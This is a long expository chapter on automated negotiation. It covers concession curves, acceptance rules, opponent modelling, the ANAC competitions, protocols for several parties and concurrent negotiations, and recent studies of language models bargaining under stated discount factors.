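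Each program has a utility function that scores every offer from 0 to 1. In the simplest tests this function is additive. If the film counts for 0.6 of a user's satisfaction, the evening for 0.3 and the cinema for 0.1, then her favourite film, on an evening she gives half marks, at her least favourite cinema has a utility of 0.6 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.75. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real time Automated Negotiation* describes a set-up in which both programs have the full list of possible offers, but neither has access to the other's utility function.

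The method for finding equilibrium packages works backward from a known last round and requires the other side's values, or at least their probabilities. Programs in these competitions have neither piece of information. Many tournaments limit negotiations by clock time, so whether there is time for another offer depends on how quickly the opponent replies.

### Concession strategies

In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings proposed several families of concession strategies, which are rules that tell a program how fast to lower its demands. The best-known family depends only on time. Fatima and colleagues used it in their work on hidden deadlines. The fraction of the way that a program has moved from its opening price to its limit at time t is

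F(t) = k + (1 − k) · (t/T)^(1/e)

where T is the deadline, k is the fraction conceded in the very first offer, and e sets the shape of the curve. Suppose Mohan's program opens at £50,000 and will go up to £70,000, with k = 0.

| Time used | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £50,000 | £52,000 | £62,619 |
| 50% | £50,625 | £60,000 | £67,411 |
| 90% | £61,810 | £68,000 | £69,583 |
| 100% | £70,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 |

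Researchers call a program with e below 1 "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer to the unions. They call a program with e above 1 a "conceder".

The best concession curve depends on the opponent's curve. Suppose Aruna's program starts at £70,000 and comes down to £50,000 by the same deadline. If both programs use e = 1, their prices meet at £60,000 halfway through. If Aruna's program switches to e = 0.2, they meet at about £65,100, three-quarters of the way through. If Mohan's program then switches too, the price returns to £60,000, but the deal comes 87% of the way through. If both used e = 0.02, a three-minute negotiation would reach a deal with about two and a half seconds left, and one slow message could prevent it.

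Fatima and colleagues used simulations to choose between two Boulware curves. In one case, a buyer benefits from a late deal and knows that the seller has one of two deadlines, both earlier than his own. He can plan to raise his offer to the seller's limit by the first date or by the second, but if he plans for the second and the seller leaves on the first, he gets nothing. With the values they tried, planning for the later date was better only if the chance of the early deadline was below about 30%. That threshold rose when the two dates were further apart.

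Another family of strategies responds to the opponent's moves. In one version of tit-for-tat, the program copies the other side's last percentage change, so if Aruna lowers her price by 2%, Mohan's program raises its offer by 2%. People on eBay reciprocate concessions similarly. A tit-for-tat program concedes little to a stubborn opponent, but two of them can get stuck if neither makes the first real concession.

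With several issues, a program's concession curve sets a target utility instead of a price, and the program looks for an offer close to that target. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues (2017), in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, tested a conceder whose target is 1 − √t, where t runs from 0 to 1 over the negotiation, so the target falls to 0.5 a quarter of the way through. The program picks at random among offers within 0.05 of the target. This random choice is wasteful because two offers that are equally good for the program's user can differ greatly in value to the opponent.

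### When to accept

A program also needs a rule for accepting offers. Fatima and colleagues use the usual one, which accepts any offer at least as good as the one the program is about to make. This rule works badly near the deadline for a program that concedes late. With e = 0.02 and 99% of the time gone, Mohan's program is about to offer £62,100, so it would refuse £65,000, even though it may never receive another offer and a failed sale leaves Mohan with nothing.

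Designers can add a second rule for the last moments, such as accepting anything better than no deal. But an opponent that has played against the program before can learn to wait until then and ask for nearly everything, which turns the ending into an ultimatum game. As a compromise, the program can accept a late offer only if it beats the opponent's other recent offers, since a better one is then unlikely to arrive in time.

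### Working out what the opponent wants

A program has to estimate its opponent's preferences to choose well among offers that its own user values equally. Turn-taking helps because every counter-offer is evidence of those preferences. Kaptein, in *A Survey on Multilateral Negotiation Models with Alternating Offers Protocol*, lists techniques ranging from neural networks that predict the next counter-offer to Bayesian learning, which revises the probabilities of several hypotheses after each offer.

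Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the other friend, that he cares most about the evening or that he cares most about the film. The program assumes he will ask for Friday 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. After one offer that includes Friday, the probability that he cares most about the evening rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, and after a second such offer it rises to 90%.

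A program usually needs more than two hypotheses. The four films can be ranked in 24 ways, the evenings and the cinemas in 6 ways each, and the three issues in 6 orders of importance. That makes 5,184 combinations, without accounting for how much more one thing matters than another. Designers can reduce the work by having the program learn about each issue separately.

Counting how often each option appears in the offers takes much less computation. If the friend has asked for Friday in nine of ten offers while changing the film nearly every time, a frequency model estimates that he likes Friday and cares more about the evening than the film. This method assumes that people begin with their favourite options and give up the unimportant ones first. Ten identical offers provide almost no information about an opponent's priorities, since every issue then looks equally important.

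With either kind of model, the program can search the offers near its own target for the one the opponent should like best. This works like the earlier exchange of strawberries for cherries, except that the program has to guess the opponent's values.

### The competition since 2010

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) in 2010. Seven programs entered, and Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won. The programs ran on Genius, a platform for testing negotiating programs against each other in many domains. A domain is a set of issues and options together with the parties' preferences. In the main format, programs negotiate with each other in a range of domains, and the one with the highest average utility wins.

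The first editions of the competition used two parties and additive utilities, adding one complication at a time. In 2011 deals could lose value with delay, and HardHeaded won. It conceded slowly and used frequency counts to choose its offers. In 2012 the organisers gave the parties private reservation values, and CUHKAgent won. In 2013 programs could keep records from earlier negotiations, and The Fawkes won.

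Later editions changed the basic problem further. The 2014 domains were large and non-linear, so the value of one option could depend on another. In 2015 three programs had to agree within three minutes. A league against human opponents followed in 2017. In 2019 programs had only a partial ranking of their own users' preferences. A separate league, in which programs trade in a simulated supply chain, began the same year. By 2024 the main negotiation league had moved to NegMAS, a Python library, and each program knew the opponent's utility function but not its reservation value. In 2025 one party had to make a series of linked deals.

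ANAC's formats have changed since its first editions, but according to de Jonge, in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, researchers still widely use the two-party, additive domains from those editions as their default test.

### A program that learns nothing

De Jonge wrote a very short strategy called MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers") to show that these domains are too easy. MiCRO has no model of the opponent and no concession curve.

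1. Sort all possible offers from best to worst for the program's own user.
2. Count how many different offers the program has made so far, and how many different ones it has received.
3. If it has made no more than it has received, make the next offer on the list, as long as that is better than no deal.
4. If it has made more, repeat an earlier offer.
5. Accept any offer at least as good as the worst one the program is currently prepared to make.

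Suppose there are six possible deals. Program 1's user ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F, and program 2's user ranks them F, D, E, A, C, B. If both run MiCRO, program 1 opens with A and program 2 answers with F. They continue with B and D, then C and E, and then program 1 offers D. Program 2's next offer would be A, which its user likes less than D, so it accepts D.

MiCRO soon stops conceding to an opponent that repeats a single demand, so the opponent can't gain by refusing to concede, though the talks may fail.

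MiCRO outperformed the strongest programs from the 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 competitions. In *MiCRO Agent 2022*, a note on the version he entered in the 2022 competition, de Jonge (2022) adds that MiCRO is provably optimal in certain types of domain, given mild assumptions about the opponents. He concludes from the results that researchers should stop using the old domains.

That conclusion seems right. If a program that learns nothing beats programs built around learning, a good score in these domains is poor evidence that a new learning method works. But learning may still be useful in other domains, and there are fairly obvious cases where MiCRO should struggle.

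MiCRO measures concessions by counting offers, which is fair only if both users lose about the same amount with each new offer. If the first friend doesn't care which cinema they go to, each choice of film and evening gives her three equally good offers. Her program can make all three without giving anything up, while an opponent running MiCRO moves three places down its list, and each step may leave its user worse off.

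Large domains are a problem for the MiCRO strategy. With ten issues and ten options for each, there are ten billion possible offers. At a thousand offers a second, two programs could make at most 180,000 in three minutes, so two copies of MiCRO would reach the deadline still proposing deals close to their favourites. They would also have to sort all ten billion offers by preference before they began. In November 2026 de Jonge added a chapter on large and complex domains to his textbook, *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025).

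### How much depends on the field

One objection to tournaments is that a program's score depends on which others entered. Suppose a hard program never concedes, a soft one concedes quickly, and a matching one concedes only in return for concessions. The table gives invented but plausible utilities for the program in each row.

| | Against hard | Against soft | Against matching |
|---|---|---|---|
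| Hard | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Soft | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Matching | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In a tournament with eight soft programs, one hard and one matching, the hard program wins with an average of 0.80, ahead of 0.62 for the matching one. With eight matching programs, one hard and one soft, the matching programs win with an average of 0.54 each, and the same hard program comes last with 0.10.

de Jonge acknowledges the same dependence in MiCRO's case. Opponents can hardly exploit it, but it can't exploit weak opponents either. Beating the best programs from four different years is better evidence than winning once, yet all of those programs had already done well in tournaments. A field with more weak entrants would favour programs that take advantage of them.

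One reply is self-play, in which each program negotiates with a copy of itself. Scores then don't depend on which other programs enter, and the hard program's weakness is clear because it gets 0. However, the soft and matching programs both get 0.6, even though a hard opponent can take nearly everything from the soft one.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is more informative. The analyst treats the choice of program as a move in a larger game, fills in the payoffs from actual runs, and looks for equilibria, which are combinations of programs in which no user would gain by switching. In the example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the matching program, because a user who switched would get 0 or 0.5 instead of 0.6. If everyone used the soft program, a user could gain by switching to the hard one, which would get 0.9. Researchers therefore still use equilibrium, but as a test they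 apply afterwards to programs that never calculated one.

The method doesn't always produce a single winner. In this example, a hard program facing a soft one is also stable, since neither user would gain by switching programs while the other did not. The analysis also covers only the programs that someone has thought to include, and adding a new one can change the result.

In *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker write that no single strategy is best in all negotiation settings. They propose that designers consider which strategies could be good instead of looking for one good strategy. A designer can leave parameters such as e open and let an optimiser choose them for the expected domains and opponents. This accepts the objection rather than answering it, and the difficulty becomes predicting which opponents the program will meet.

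### Ranked options and no repeated offers

Small changes to the rules can make the equilibrium easy to find again. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) studies a protocol by the economist Nejat Anbarci that forbids repeating an offer either party has already made. Each refusal therefore permanently removes an option, so talks over six options last at most six rounds. The parties only rank the options, which is easier for people than giving each a number. Both must prefer any deal to none, so they accept the last remaining option.

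The two rankings used for MiCRO above come from their example. Player 1 opens, so player 2 receives offers in rounds one, three and five. She can refuse all three and so avoid her three worst options, A, C and B. Player 1 can refuse in rounds two and four, but by round six only one option is left, so he can avoid only his two worst, E and F, which leaves D. If both players know each other's rankings, D is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium result. The two copies of MiCRO also agreed on D.

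Making the first offer is a disadvantage here when the number of options is even, unlike in Rubinstein's game. If player 2 made the first offer, player 1 would have the extra refusal, and the result would be A.

When both parties dislike the same option, one of them should eliminate it first. Suppose player 2 likes A slightly more than E, so that her ranking is F, D, A, E, C, B. E is now among her three worst options and player 1's two worst. He offers E and she refuses it, which leaves five options. Each can refuse two more, D and F for him and C and B for her, so they end up with A.

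Each party offers an option that both would refuse, if there is one, and otherwise the option that the other party likes least. Hazon and colleagues proved that these strategies form an equilibrium and that a computer can find them in time proportional to the number of options. Anbarci's earlier method took time proportional to the square of that number.

Under a rule called rational compromise, both parties go down their rankings at the same pace until their lists share at least one option. In the first example, the top three options on each list don't overlap, but A and D are in both top fours. The equilibrium result is always one of the options that the rule selects, even though the parties don't have to make their offers in that order.

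If neither party knows the other's ranking, no strategies are optimal for every possible ranking. But each party can still use refusals to rule out its worst options. In the six-option game, the opener can always avoid his two worst options, and the other party can always avoid her three worst. Hazon and colleagues show that strategies that secure the best such guarantee form an equilibrium among players who prepare for the worst case.

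In their experiment, 150 people negotiated under these rules with each other or with a program that played the equilibrium strategy. The ten test cases varied in how much the two sides' rankings conflicted. People often departed from the equilibrium strategies but still tended to reach the equilibrium deals, and the program did significantly better than the human negotiators.

This is surprising given the laboratory games with a shrinking pie and earlier studies in which equilibrium-playing programs did badly against people. The equilibrium may be less demanding here because people can get most of the way to it by repeatedly refusing the lower half of their lists, without working backwards. It is also a compromise between the two rankings, whereas the equilibrium in a shrinking-pie game can be a very unequal split that people refuse out of resentment.

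### Three or more parties

The organisers of the 2015 competition needed rules for negotiations among three programs, so they used the stacked alternating offers protocol, which Aydoğan and colleagues define formally. The parties take turns in a fixed order, and everyone sees each offer. The next party can accept the offer, replace it with another or walk away, which ends the talks for everyone. An offer becomes the deal when all the other parties accept it in succession. For example, if party 2 replaces party 1's offer, and parties 3 and 1 then accept the replacement, party 2's offer is the deal.

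A drawback of the stacked protocol is that an offer disappears as soon as someone replaces it, before the remaining parties have responded. Aydoğan and colleagues compared it with an alternative in which every party first makes an offer and then all parties vote on each offer in turn. The parties learn much more about what the others would accept, but a full round among three parties takes 3 offers and 9 votes, compared with 3 moves under the stacked protocol.

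They ran 600 three-minute negotiations under each protocol, using ten scenarios with between 216 and 2,304 possible deals. Half of the scenarios had many deals that suited everyone, and half had few. The stacked protocol produced a higher total utility. But every party in the test was the conceder described earlier, which sets its target based on time and chooses at random among offers near that target. The conceder does not use the information in the votes, so the test measured the drawbacks of voting without its main benefit.

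Neither protocol restores the single equilibrium that disappears when a third player joins Rubinstein's game. Kaptein describes several changes that do. In one, by the economists Vijay Krishna and Roberto Serrano, a player who accepts a proposed share takes it and leaves, and the others continue without that player. This works for dividing money, but not for three friends choosing a film to watch together, because the choice can't be split into shares.

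## Negotiating with several partners at once

Suppose a buyer wants one second-hand laptop, which is worth £100 to him, and finds three people selling the same model. The lowest prices they would accept are £40, £50 and £70. He offers each seller £75, and all three accept. Under the two-party protocol every acceptance is binding, so he has bought three laptops and owes £225.

Alrayes, Kafalı and Stathis (2017), in *Concurrent bilateral negotiation for open e-markets*, describe a problem that arises when a buyer instead bargains with one seller at a time. He is about to accept one seller's price when another seller enters the market. The protocol gives him no way to hold an offer, so he must either buy without hearing what the newcomer would charge or keep looking and risk losing the price he has.

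### A confirm step

*Extending Alternating-Offers Bargaining in One-to-Many and Many-to-Many Settings* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2009) changed the protocol to deal with the first problem. The buyer bargains with each seller in a separate thread and moves in all the threads at the same time. A deal now takes three steps: one party makes an offer, the other accepts it, and the party that made the offer confirms or leaves. The buyer who offered £75 to three sellers can confirm one acceptance and leave the other two threads.

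The rules would still let the buyer confirm all three deals, but the model makes every deal after the first a loss for him. His utility is his discounted gain from the first deal minus the full price of every other deal. If he bought three laptops at £75 each, he would gain £25 on the first and lose £150 on the other two, for a total of −£125 before discounting.

### Why the second-cheapest seller matters

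An and colleagues first assume that everyone knows everyone else's reserve price, discount factor and deadline, which lets them work backwards from the last round. Suppose all discount factors are 0.9 and the deadlines are far away.

When it is the sellers' turn to make offers, none of them can get more than £50. If the £40 seller asked for £52, the £50 seller could ask for £51 and still make a profit. The undercutting stops at £50, because the £50 seller would lose money by going lower, and the £40 seller makes the sale at that price. This requires the buyer to choose the £40 seller when both ask for £50. Otherwise the £40 seller would want to ask for slightly less than £50 and would have no best price, because she could always ask for a little more and still be below £50.

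On his turn, the buyer only has to offer the £40 seller a price that is as good for her as waiting. She could sell for £50 one round later, and that £10 gain is worth £9 to her now, so he offers £49. She accepts and he confirms.

The buyer makes the same £49 offer to all three sellers, although he expects only one of them to accept. Offering the other two less would save him nothing, since he isn't going to buy from them. Offering them more would at best get him a laptop he can already buy for £49. Equal offers are therefore never worse for him than unequal ones.

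The price always lies between the lowest and second-lowest reserve prices. When there is time for only one offer, the buyer pays £40 if he makes it and £50 if the sellers make it. The table shows how much the buyer gains from having the other sellers when the deadlines are far away.

| Sellers' reserve prices | Price if the buyer offers first | Price if the sellers offer first |
|---|---|---|
| £40 only | £68.42 | £71.58 |
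| £40 and £70 | £67 | £70 |
| £40, £50 and £70 | £49 | £50 |

Competition from the £50 seller saves the buyer about £20, even though she sells nothing. A rival who wanted £80 would make no difference, because the £40 seller would accept less than £80 even without competition. For the same reason, Aruna's outside offer of £59,000 had no effect on her price.

*Alternating-Offers Bargaining in One-to-Many and Many-to-Many Settings*, a longer version of the work by An, Gatti and Lesser, compares this result with an auction in which the cheapest seller wins and receives the second-lowest reserve price. The buyer pays £50 in the auction and £50 or less by bargaining. The comparison overstates the advantage of bargaining, because the bargaining model assumes that the buyer already knows the sellers' reserve prices, whereas the auction gives sellers a reason to report them truthfully.

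### How much the buyer has to know

The buyer doesn't need all of this knowledge. In the laptop example, the price depends on the limits, patience and deadlines of the buyer and the £40 seller, and on the second seller's reserve price of £50. The buyer doesn't need to know how patient the second seller is, or anything about the third seller except that her reserve price is above £50. An and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the buyer's limit is far enough above the sellers' limits and, if the buyer offers first, the second seller can stay long enough to make a counter-offer and complete a deal on it. With these discount factors, each rival's reserve price must be no more than about £71.58.

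The algorithm for two-party talks with one uncertain deadline also works here when either the buyer's deadline or the cheapest seller's is uncertain, if competition from the second seller caps the offers. It does not apply when both deadlines are uncertain.

A hidden reserve price causes more trouble, even with one seller. Suppose a seller would accept as little as £10, the discount factor is 0.6, and the buyer makes one offer, after which the seller can make one. There is a 70% chance that the buyer would pay up to £100 and a 30% chance that he would pay only up to £30. In the last round, the seller would rather ask for £100 and succeed 70% of the time than ask for £30. Waiting is therefore worth enough to her that she refuses any opening offer below £47.80, which is more than the £30 buyer would pay.

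The two kinds of buyer can't behave differently either. If only the £30 buyer opened with an offer sure to be rejected, the seller would take it as proof of a low limit and then ask for £30. The £100 buyer would make the same offer, because buying at £30 a round later is worth £42 to him now, while the £64 he would otherwise have to offer leaves him only £36. So there is no equilibrium in which each buyer follows a predictable plan. If the lower limit is £60 instead of £30, there are two such equilibria. In one, both kinds of buyer open at £47.80. In the other, only the £100 buyer makes a serious offer, of £64.

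Competition can remove the difficulty. If a second seller would take £25, the first can't ask for more than that in the last round, whatever the buyer's limit is. She will then accept £19 at the start, and both kinds of buyer can afford to offer it.

### Several buyers as well

With many buyers and many sellers, each trading one item, everyone again makes the same offer to all possible partners, and all trades at a given time happen at the same price. The scarcer side has the advantage. Suppose a second buyer with a limit of £100 wants one of the three laptops, and there is time for only one round of offers. The price is now £50 if the buyers make the offers and £70 if the sellers do, up from £40 and £50 respectively with one buyer.

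Under full information the cheapest sellers make the sales, so the outcome is efficient. Computing it can be slow, because the running time given in the longer version of the 2009 paper grows exponentially with the number of traders on the smaller side. The 2009 paper itself described the work as essentially no harder than for two-party talks. The difficulty is that whether traders with expiring deadlines make a deal now determines who is left to compete in the next round, so the algorithm has to consider many possible combinations.

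### A coordinator for the threads

Most programs that run several negotiations at once follow practical rules, as the competition programs do. The advice to treat every seller alike is less convincing when the buyer doesn't know the sellers' reserve prices. If he can't tell which seller is cheapest or which is desperate to sell, he may learn more by bargaining differently with each.

Nguyen and Jennings published one such design in 2004, in *Coordinating multiple concurrent negotiations*. Each thread bargains with one seller, and a coordinator chooses the thread's concession strategy. The coordinator assumes that each seller either concedes readily or is tough. For every pairing of strategy and seller, it estimates the chance of a deal and the deal's average utility. The paper illustrates the choice with these values and also includes a linear strategy, which never comes out best.

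| Buyer's strategy | Against a conceding seller | Against a tough seller |
|---|---|---|
| Concede early | 35% chance, utility 0.5 | 75% chance, utility 0.4 |
| Concede late | 60% chance, utility 0.7 | 15% chance, utility 0.65 |

Suppose the coordinator estimates that 45 of 100 sellers are the type that concedes. Against the first seller, conceding early has an expected utility of 0.2438 and conceding late has 0.2426, so the coordinator tells the first thread to concede early. This choice treats the first seller as tough, so the coordinator then assumes that 45 of the remaining 99 sellers concede. That small increase in the proportion makes conceding late the better choice for the second thread.

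After a few rounds, the coordinator classifies each seller by how its offers have changed and adjusts its strategies accordingly. With the values above, it concedes late to sellers who are conceding and early to those who are not. When one thread reaches a deal, the value of that deal becomes the minimum acceptable in the other threads.

Nguyen and Jennings tested the design in simulations with up to 30 sellers and 8 issues, running each experiment 2,000 times. The closest competing design also shared the best deal so far with every thread, but never changed a thread's strategy. The coordinator's final deals were 6–8% better for the buyer than this design's and 11–21% worse than the best possible with full information. The coordinator reached only 1–2% more deals, so most of the benefit came from better terms. In 12% of the threads where it changed the strategy, it lost a deal that the original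 strategy would have reached. The design also needed a deadline of more than about ten rounds, because it couldn't classify sellers from only a few offers.

### Paying to withdraw

In this design the buyer could collect provisional deals and drop all but the best at the deadline, while the sellers could not withdraw. Nguyen and Jennings, in *Reasoning about commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations*, called this unrealistic and allowed both sides to withdraw for a fee. They adapted an idea from Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser, who had studied contracts that either party can leave by paying the other.

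The fee for withdrawing from a deal is a percentage of the deal's value. The percentage rises from the moment of agreement to the buyer's deadline, because a later withdrawal leaves less time to find a replacement. Suppose the buyer makes a deal with a utility of 0.58 in round 6 of 10, and the fee rises from 5% in that round to 10% in round 10. By round 9 the fee is 8.75% of 0.58, or about 0.05, so the buyer should switch only to a deal with a utility above 0.63. Before accepting any deal, the program also predicts the other sellers' next offers from their recent concessions. A patient buyer turns down a deal that looks poor compared with those predictions, particularly early on.

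Simulations with 1,000 runs per experiment showed what happens as the fee rises from 5% to 100% of the deal's value.

| Sellers | Negotiations that end in a deal | Buyer's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always leave for a better offer | 97% falls to 84% | 0.61 falls to 0.46 |
| Leave for a better offer half the time | 98% falls to 92% | 0.62 falls to 0.43 |
| Never leave | Every provisional deal lasts unless the buyer replaces it | 0.63 falls to 0.40 |

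In the simulations, high fees for breaking a deal mostly trapped the buyer in the first acceptable deal instead of protecting it from unreliable sellers. When that seller left anyway, little time remained to replace the deal. At the highest fees, the buyer did worst with loyal sellers, who never had to pay compensation. A buyer who turned down mediocre early deals got better final terms, and at least as many final deals, as one who accepted every deal offered. These results depend on how tempting the alternatives are, and the simulated sellers who received an outside offer always received the best one possible.

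### Reserving an offer

Alrayes and colleagues designed the CONAN strategy (short for "concurrent negotiating agents") for markets where traders come and go. The protocol it uses lets a buyer ask a seller to reserve a price. If the seller agrees, the buyer can keep bargaining elsewhere, and either side can still cancel by paying a penalty.

CONAN decides how far each offer should move from the buyer's opening price towards his limit by combining two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures market pressure and rises when there are fewer sellers, more competing buyers or a higher ratio of demand to supply. The second measures the buyer's own position and rises as time passes, when sellers reply slowly or concede little, when he holds no reserved offer, and when he is eager to buy. Suppose a buyer opens at £700 for a laptop and would pay up to £900, the scores are 0.3 and 0.6, and CONAN weights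 them equally. It moves 45% of the way and offers £790. If a seller reserves the laptop at that price, CONAN moves only 40.5% of the way with the other sellers and offers them £781.

Alrayes and colleagues tested CONAN in a simulated market against sellers that used standard concession strategies or programs from the 2011 negotiation competition. They varied how much the buyers' and sellers' price ranges overlapped. When the overlap was only 10%, three of the competition programs accepted prices at which they lost money because their designers had assumed a full overlap, and the experimenters had to correct the programs. CONAN gave buyers significantly higher average utility than a strategy by Colin Williams and colleagues, which had outperformed Nguyen and Jennings' coordinator.

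Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), including two of CONAN's designers, repeated this comparison in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation*, using markets with few traders and long deadlines. With a 60% overlap and sellers who conceded early, successful buyers averaged a utility of 0.27 with CONAN and 0.18 with Williams' strategy. Buyers reached a deal 81% of the time with CONAN and 78% of the time with Williams' strategy.

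### Learning from existing strategies

Bagga and colleagues used the two strategies to train a neural network. The network first learned to imitate one of them from 500 simulated negotiations, then trained in 500 more by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. One part of the program chose the moves and another learned to estimate how good they were.

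In the same market, the network that started from CONAN raised the average utility from 0.27 to 0.29 and the success rate from 81% to 87%, and cut the average time to a deal from 173 seconds to 68. A network trained without that start did very badly. It usually agreed within a second, and its average utility was −0.38, which means it was paying more than the buyer's limit.

The trained network also adapted to sellers who used a different strategy. After training against sellers who played tit-for-tat, it reached deals with early conceders 87% of the time, compared with 71% for a network that had only imitated CONAN. But the first network had 500 further simulations to adjust to the new sellers, and the second had none. The experiment therefore shows that retraining works, but gives little evidence of how the network would do against an unfamiliar seller it met once. All the sellers also followed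 fixed strategies and bargained only over price.

### When the buyer needs several deals

*Bargaining Chips* observes that most research on simultaneous negotiations assumes that the agent wants a single deal, although firms often need to combine several. An auction in which suppliers bid on combinations of goods can handle this, but finding the best set of bids is NP-complete, which may have discouraged firms from using such auctions.

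In the supply-chain league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, programs negotiate with several partners at once. Each program tries to make the most profit by running a factory that buys an input, turns it into a product and sells it. The simpler version has two layers of factories. The simulator supplies the first layer with raw materials and gives the second layer orders from final customers. Every simulated day, factories in one layer negotiate quantities and unit prices with those in the other, using alternating offers in many simultaneous negotiations. Goods can't be kept overnight, so a factory pays to dispose of any surplus, and it pays a penalty if it can't deliver what it promised. In the fuller version, factories can store goods and agree on future deliveries, so today's contracts also affect later negotiations.

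Suppose a factory needs 10 units today and has time for only one more round of offers. Each of three suppliers has a 50% chance of accepting any reasonable request, and an agreement is binding as soon as a supplier accepts.

| Request to each supplier | Chance of too little | Chance of exactly 10 | Chance of too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 units | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

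The better request depends on whether a shortage costs more than a surplus, and it changes with every reply. If one supplier has already agreed to 5 units, another 5 are valuable and any more are a burden, so the factory can't judge an offer from the second supplier without guessing what the third will do. A confirm step would help by letting the factory see all the replies before choosing among them. Nguyen and Jennings' coordinator would not be enough, because it gives its threads only the value of the best deal so far, and here the value of each deal depends on the others.

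## Language models as negotiators

In the supply-chain league, a designer writes the rules by which each program bargains. Someone who delegates to a language model instead writes a prompt, a few paragraphs that describe the item, the price limit and the goal. The model produces both the offers and the arguments for them. The prompt expresses patience and reservation values in words, alongside other wording that bargaining theory treats as irrelevant. If the theory describes these negotiations, changing one of its variables should move the price in the predicted direction and by about the predicted amount, while changing only the wording should not affect the price.

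### What impatience means for software

A language model loses nothing by waiting, and each of its bargaining rounds takes seconds. If its owner discounts money at 10% a year, a ten-second round reduces the value of a £10,000 deal by about 0.03p. The discount factor in Rubinstein's model therefore has to represent something other than the program's impatience.

The discount factor in Rubinstein's model can represent losses from delay, such as those of a factory owner whose plant stands idle until parts arrive. It can also be a rule of the game that shrinks the payoff after each refusal. GLEE, a set of economic games for language models and people, has such a rule, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) notes that players see it described as "inflation". The discount factor can also represent the risk that talks break down before the next round.

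Finally, a model's patience can be a number in the prompt. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) calls this number strategic patience and the owner's real cost of delay economic patience. The two are the same for people who bargain for themselves, but an owner who delegates can tell a model to act as if each round cost 10% of the deal when it really costs nothing.

Researchers have also inferred discount factors from behaviour. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item. Each copy knew both sides' price limits, and the seller made the first offer. The prompts gave no discount factor, but told the models either to be patient or that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. Busy sellers got about 78% of the surplus and patient ones about 63%. In Rubinstein's model the first mover gets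 1/(1 + d) of the surplus, so these shares correspond to discount factors of 0.28 and 0.59.

The difference is in the direction Rubinstein's model predicts, and once the surplus was large enough, the shares stayed roughly constant as it grew. But a discount factor of 0.59 would mean that even the "patient" models lost 41% of the value by waiting one round, and nothing in the prompt suggested such a loss. A high opening price that drew the buyer's counter-offers upwards would produce the same split.

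### Prompts that state the discount factors

Liang and Xu put exact numbers in the prompt. A seller that makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer that resells them for 60 bargain over a contract's quantity and total payment. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 or 40 units, while the seller thinks the two are equally likely. Each side knows both discount factors, and the talks end after ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 such negotiations.

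The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus in the two most lopsided settings.

| Discount factors | Equilibrium | Models against copies of themselves | Leading models of different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The more patient side did better, as in Rubinstein's model but unlike in the laboratory games over 60 shekels. But the splits were much closer to even than in the model's equilibrium, and who made the first offer hardly mattered.

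In Liang and Xu's calculation, patience explains about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share. They report this as 90% of the explained variation, but the four factors in the calculation together explain only about 15% of the total. The calculation also leaves out which company made the model. When buyer and seller ran the same model, buyers got 91% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 38% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That gap is wider than the one between the two rows of the table.

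The models agreed in 98.9% of the talks but took about three rounds, compared with an average of 1.25 in equilibrium. Measured by the discount factors in the prompts, they lost about a third of the possible surplus, mostly to delay. For an owner whom delay did not actually hurt, the loss would have been under 5%. When the prompts left out discounting, talks in comparable games lengthened from 3.4 rounds to 4.0, and the ranking of the companies' models by how much their buyers won stayed the same.

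An owner might also gain by giving the model a false discount factor. In Rubinstein's model, a player whom the opponent believes to be more patient gets a larger share, so exaggerating patience should help. When sellers had a true factor of 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave 0.9. Buyers with a true factor of 0.9 should have had no reason to claim less, yet five of the nine models did better with a lower number. The opponent's prompt stated the false number as fact, but a real opponent would have no reason to believe it. Liang and Xu also varied only one side's number at a time. If both owners could exaggerate freely, both presumably would, and the advantage would disappear.

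The GLEE competition of August 2026 included a more varied set of opponents, with people, language models and fixed programs playing each other. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program that follows fixed rules and used its games to estimate the smallest share that opponents would accept. In one typical setting, where the program's own discount factor was 0.95, AI opponents that lost nothing by waiting accepted about 51% of the pot, and those with a discount factor of 0.8 accepted 28%. Rubinstein's formula for bargaining without a deadline gives 100% and 17%.

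Deadlines also mattered less than theory predicts. Following backward induction, an early version of the program offered the opponent more than half whenever the opponent would have the last offer. Srivastava and Aglan call this their largest design error, because most players settled near an even split and the program was giving money away. Opponents were especially likely to accept offers of exactly half. In games with hidden discount factors and no announced last round, they accepted 83% of these offers, but only 61% of offers of 48%.

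### Reservation values and bargaining strength

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies bargaining in which each party knows only its own reservation price, as on eBay, and delay carries no penalty. Five models conducted 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds over second-hand goods and Amazon products. In a third of them, the buyer's reservation price was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal.

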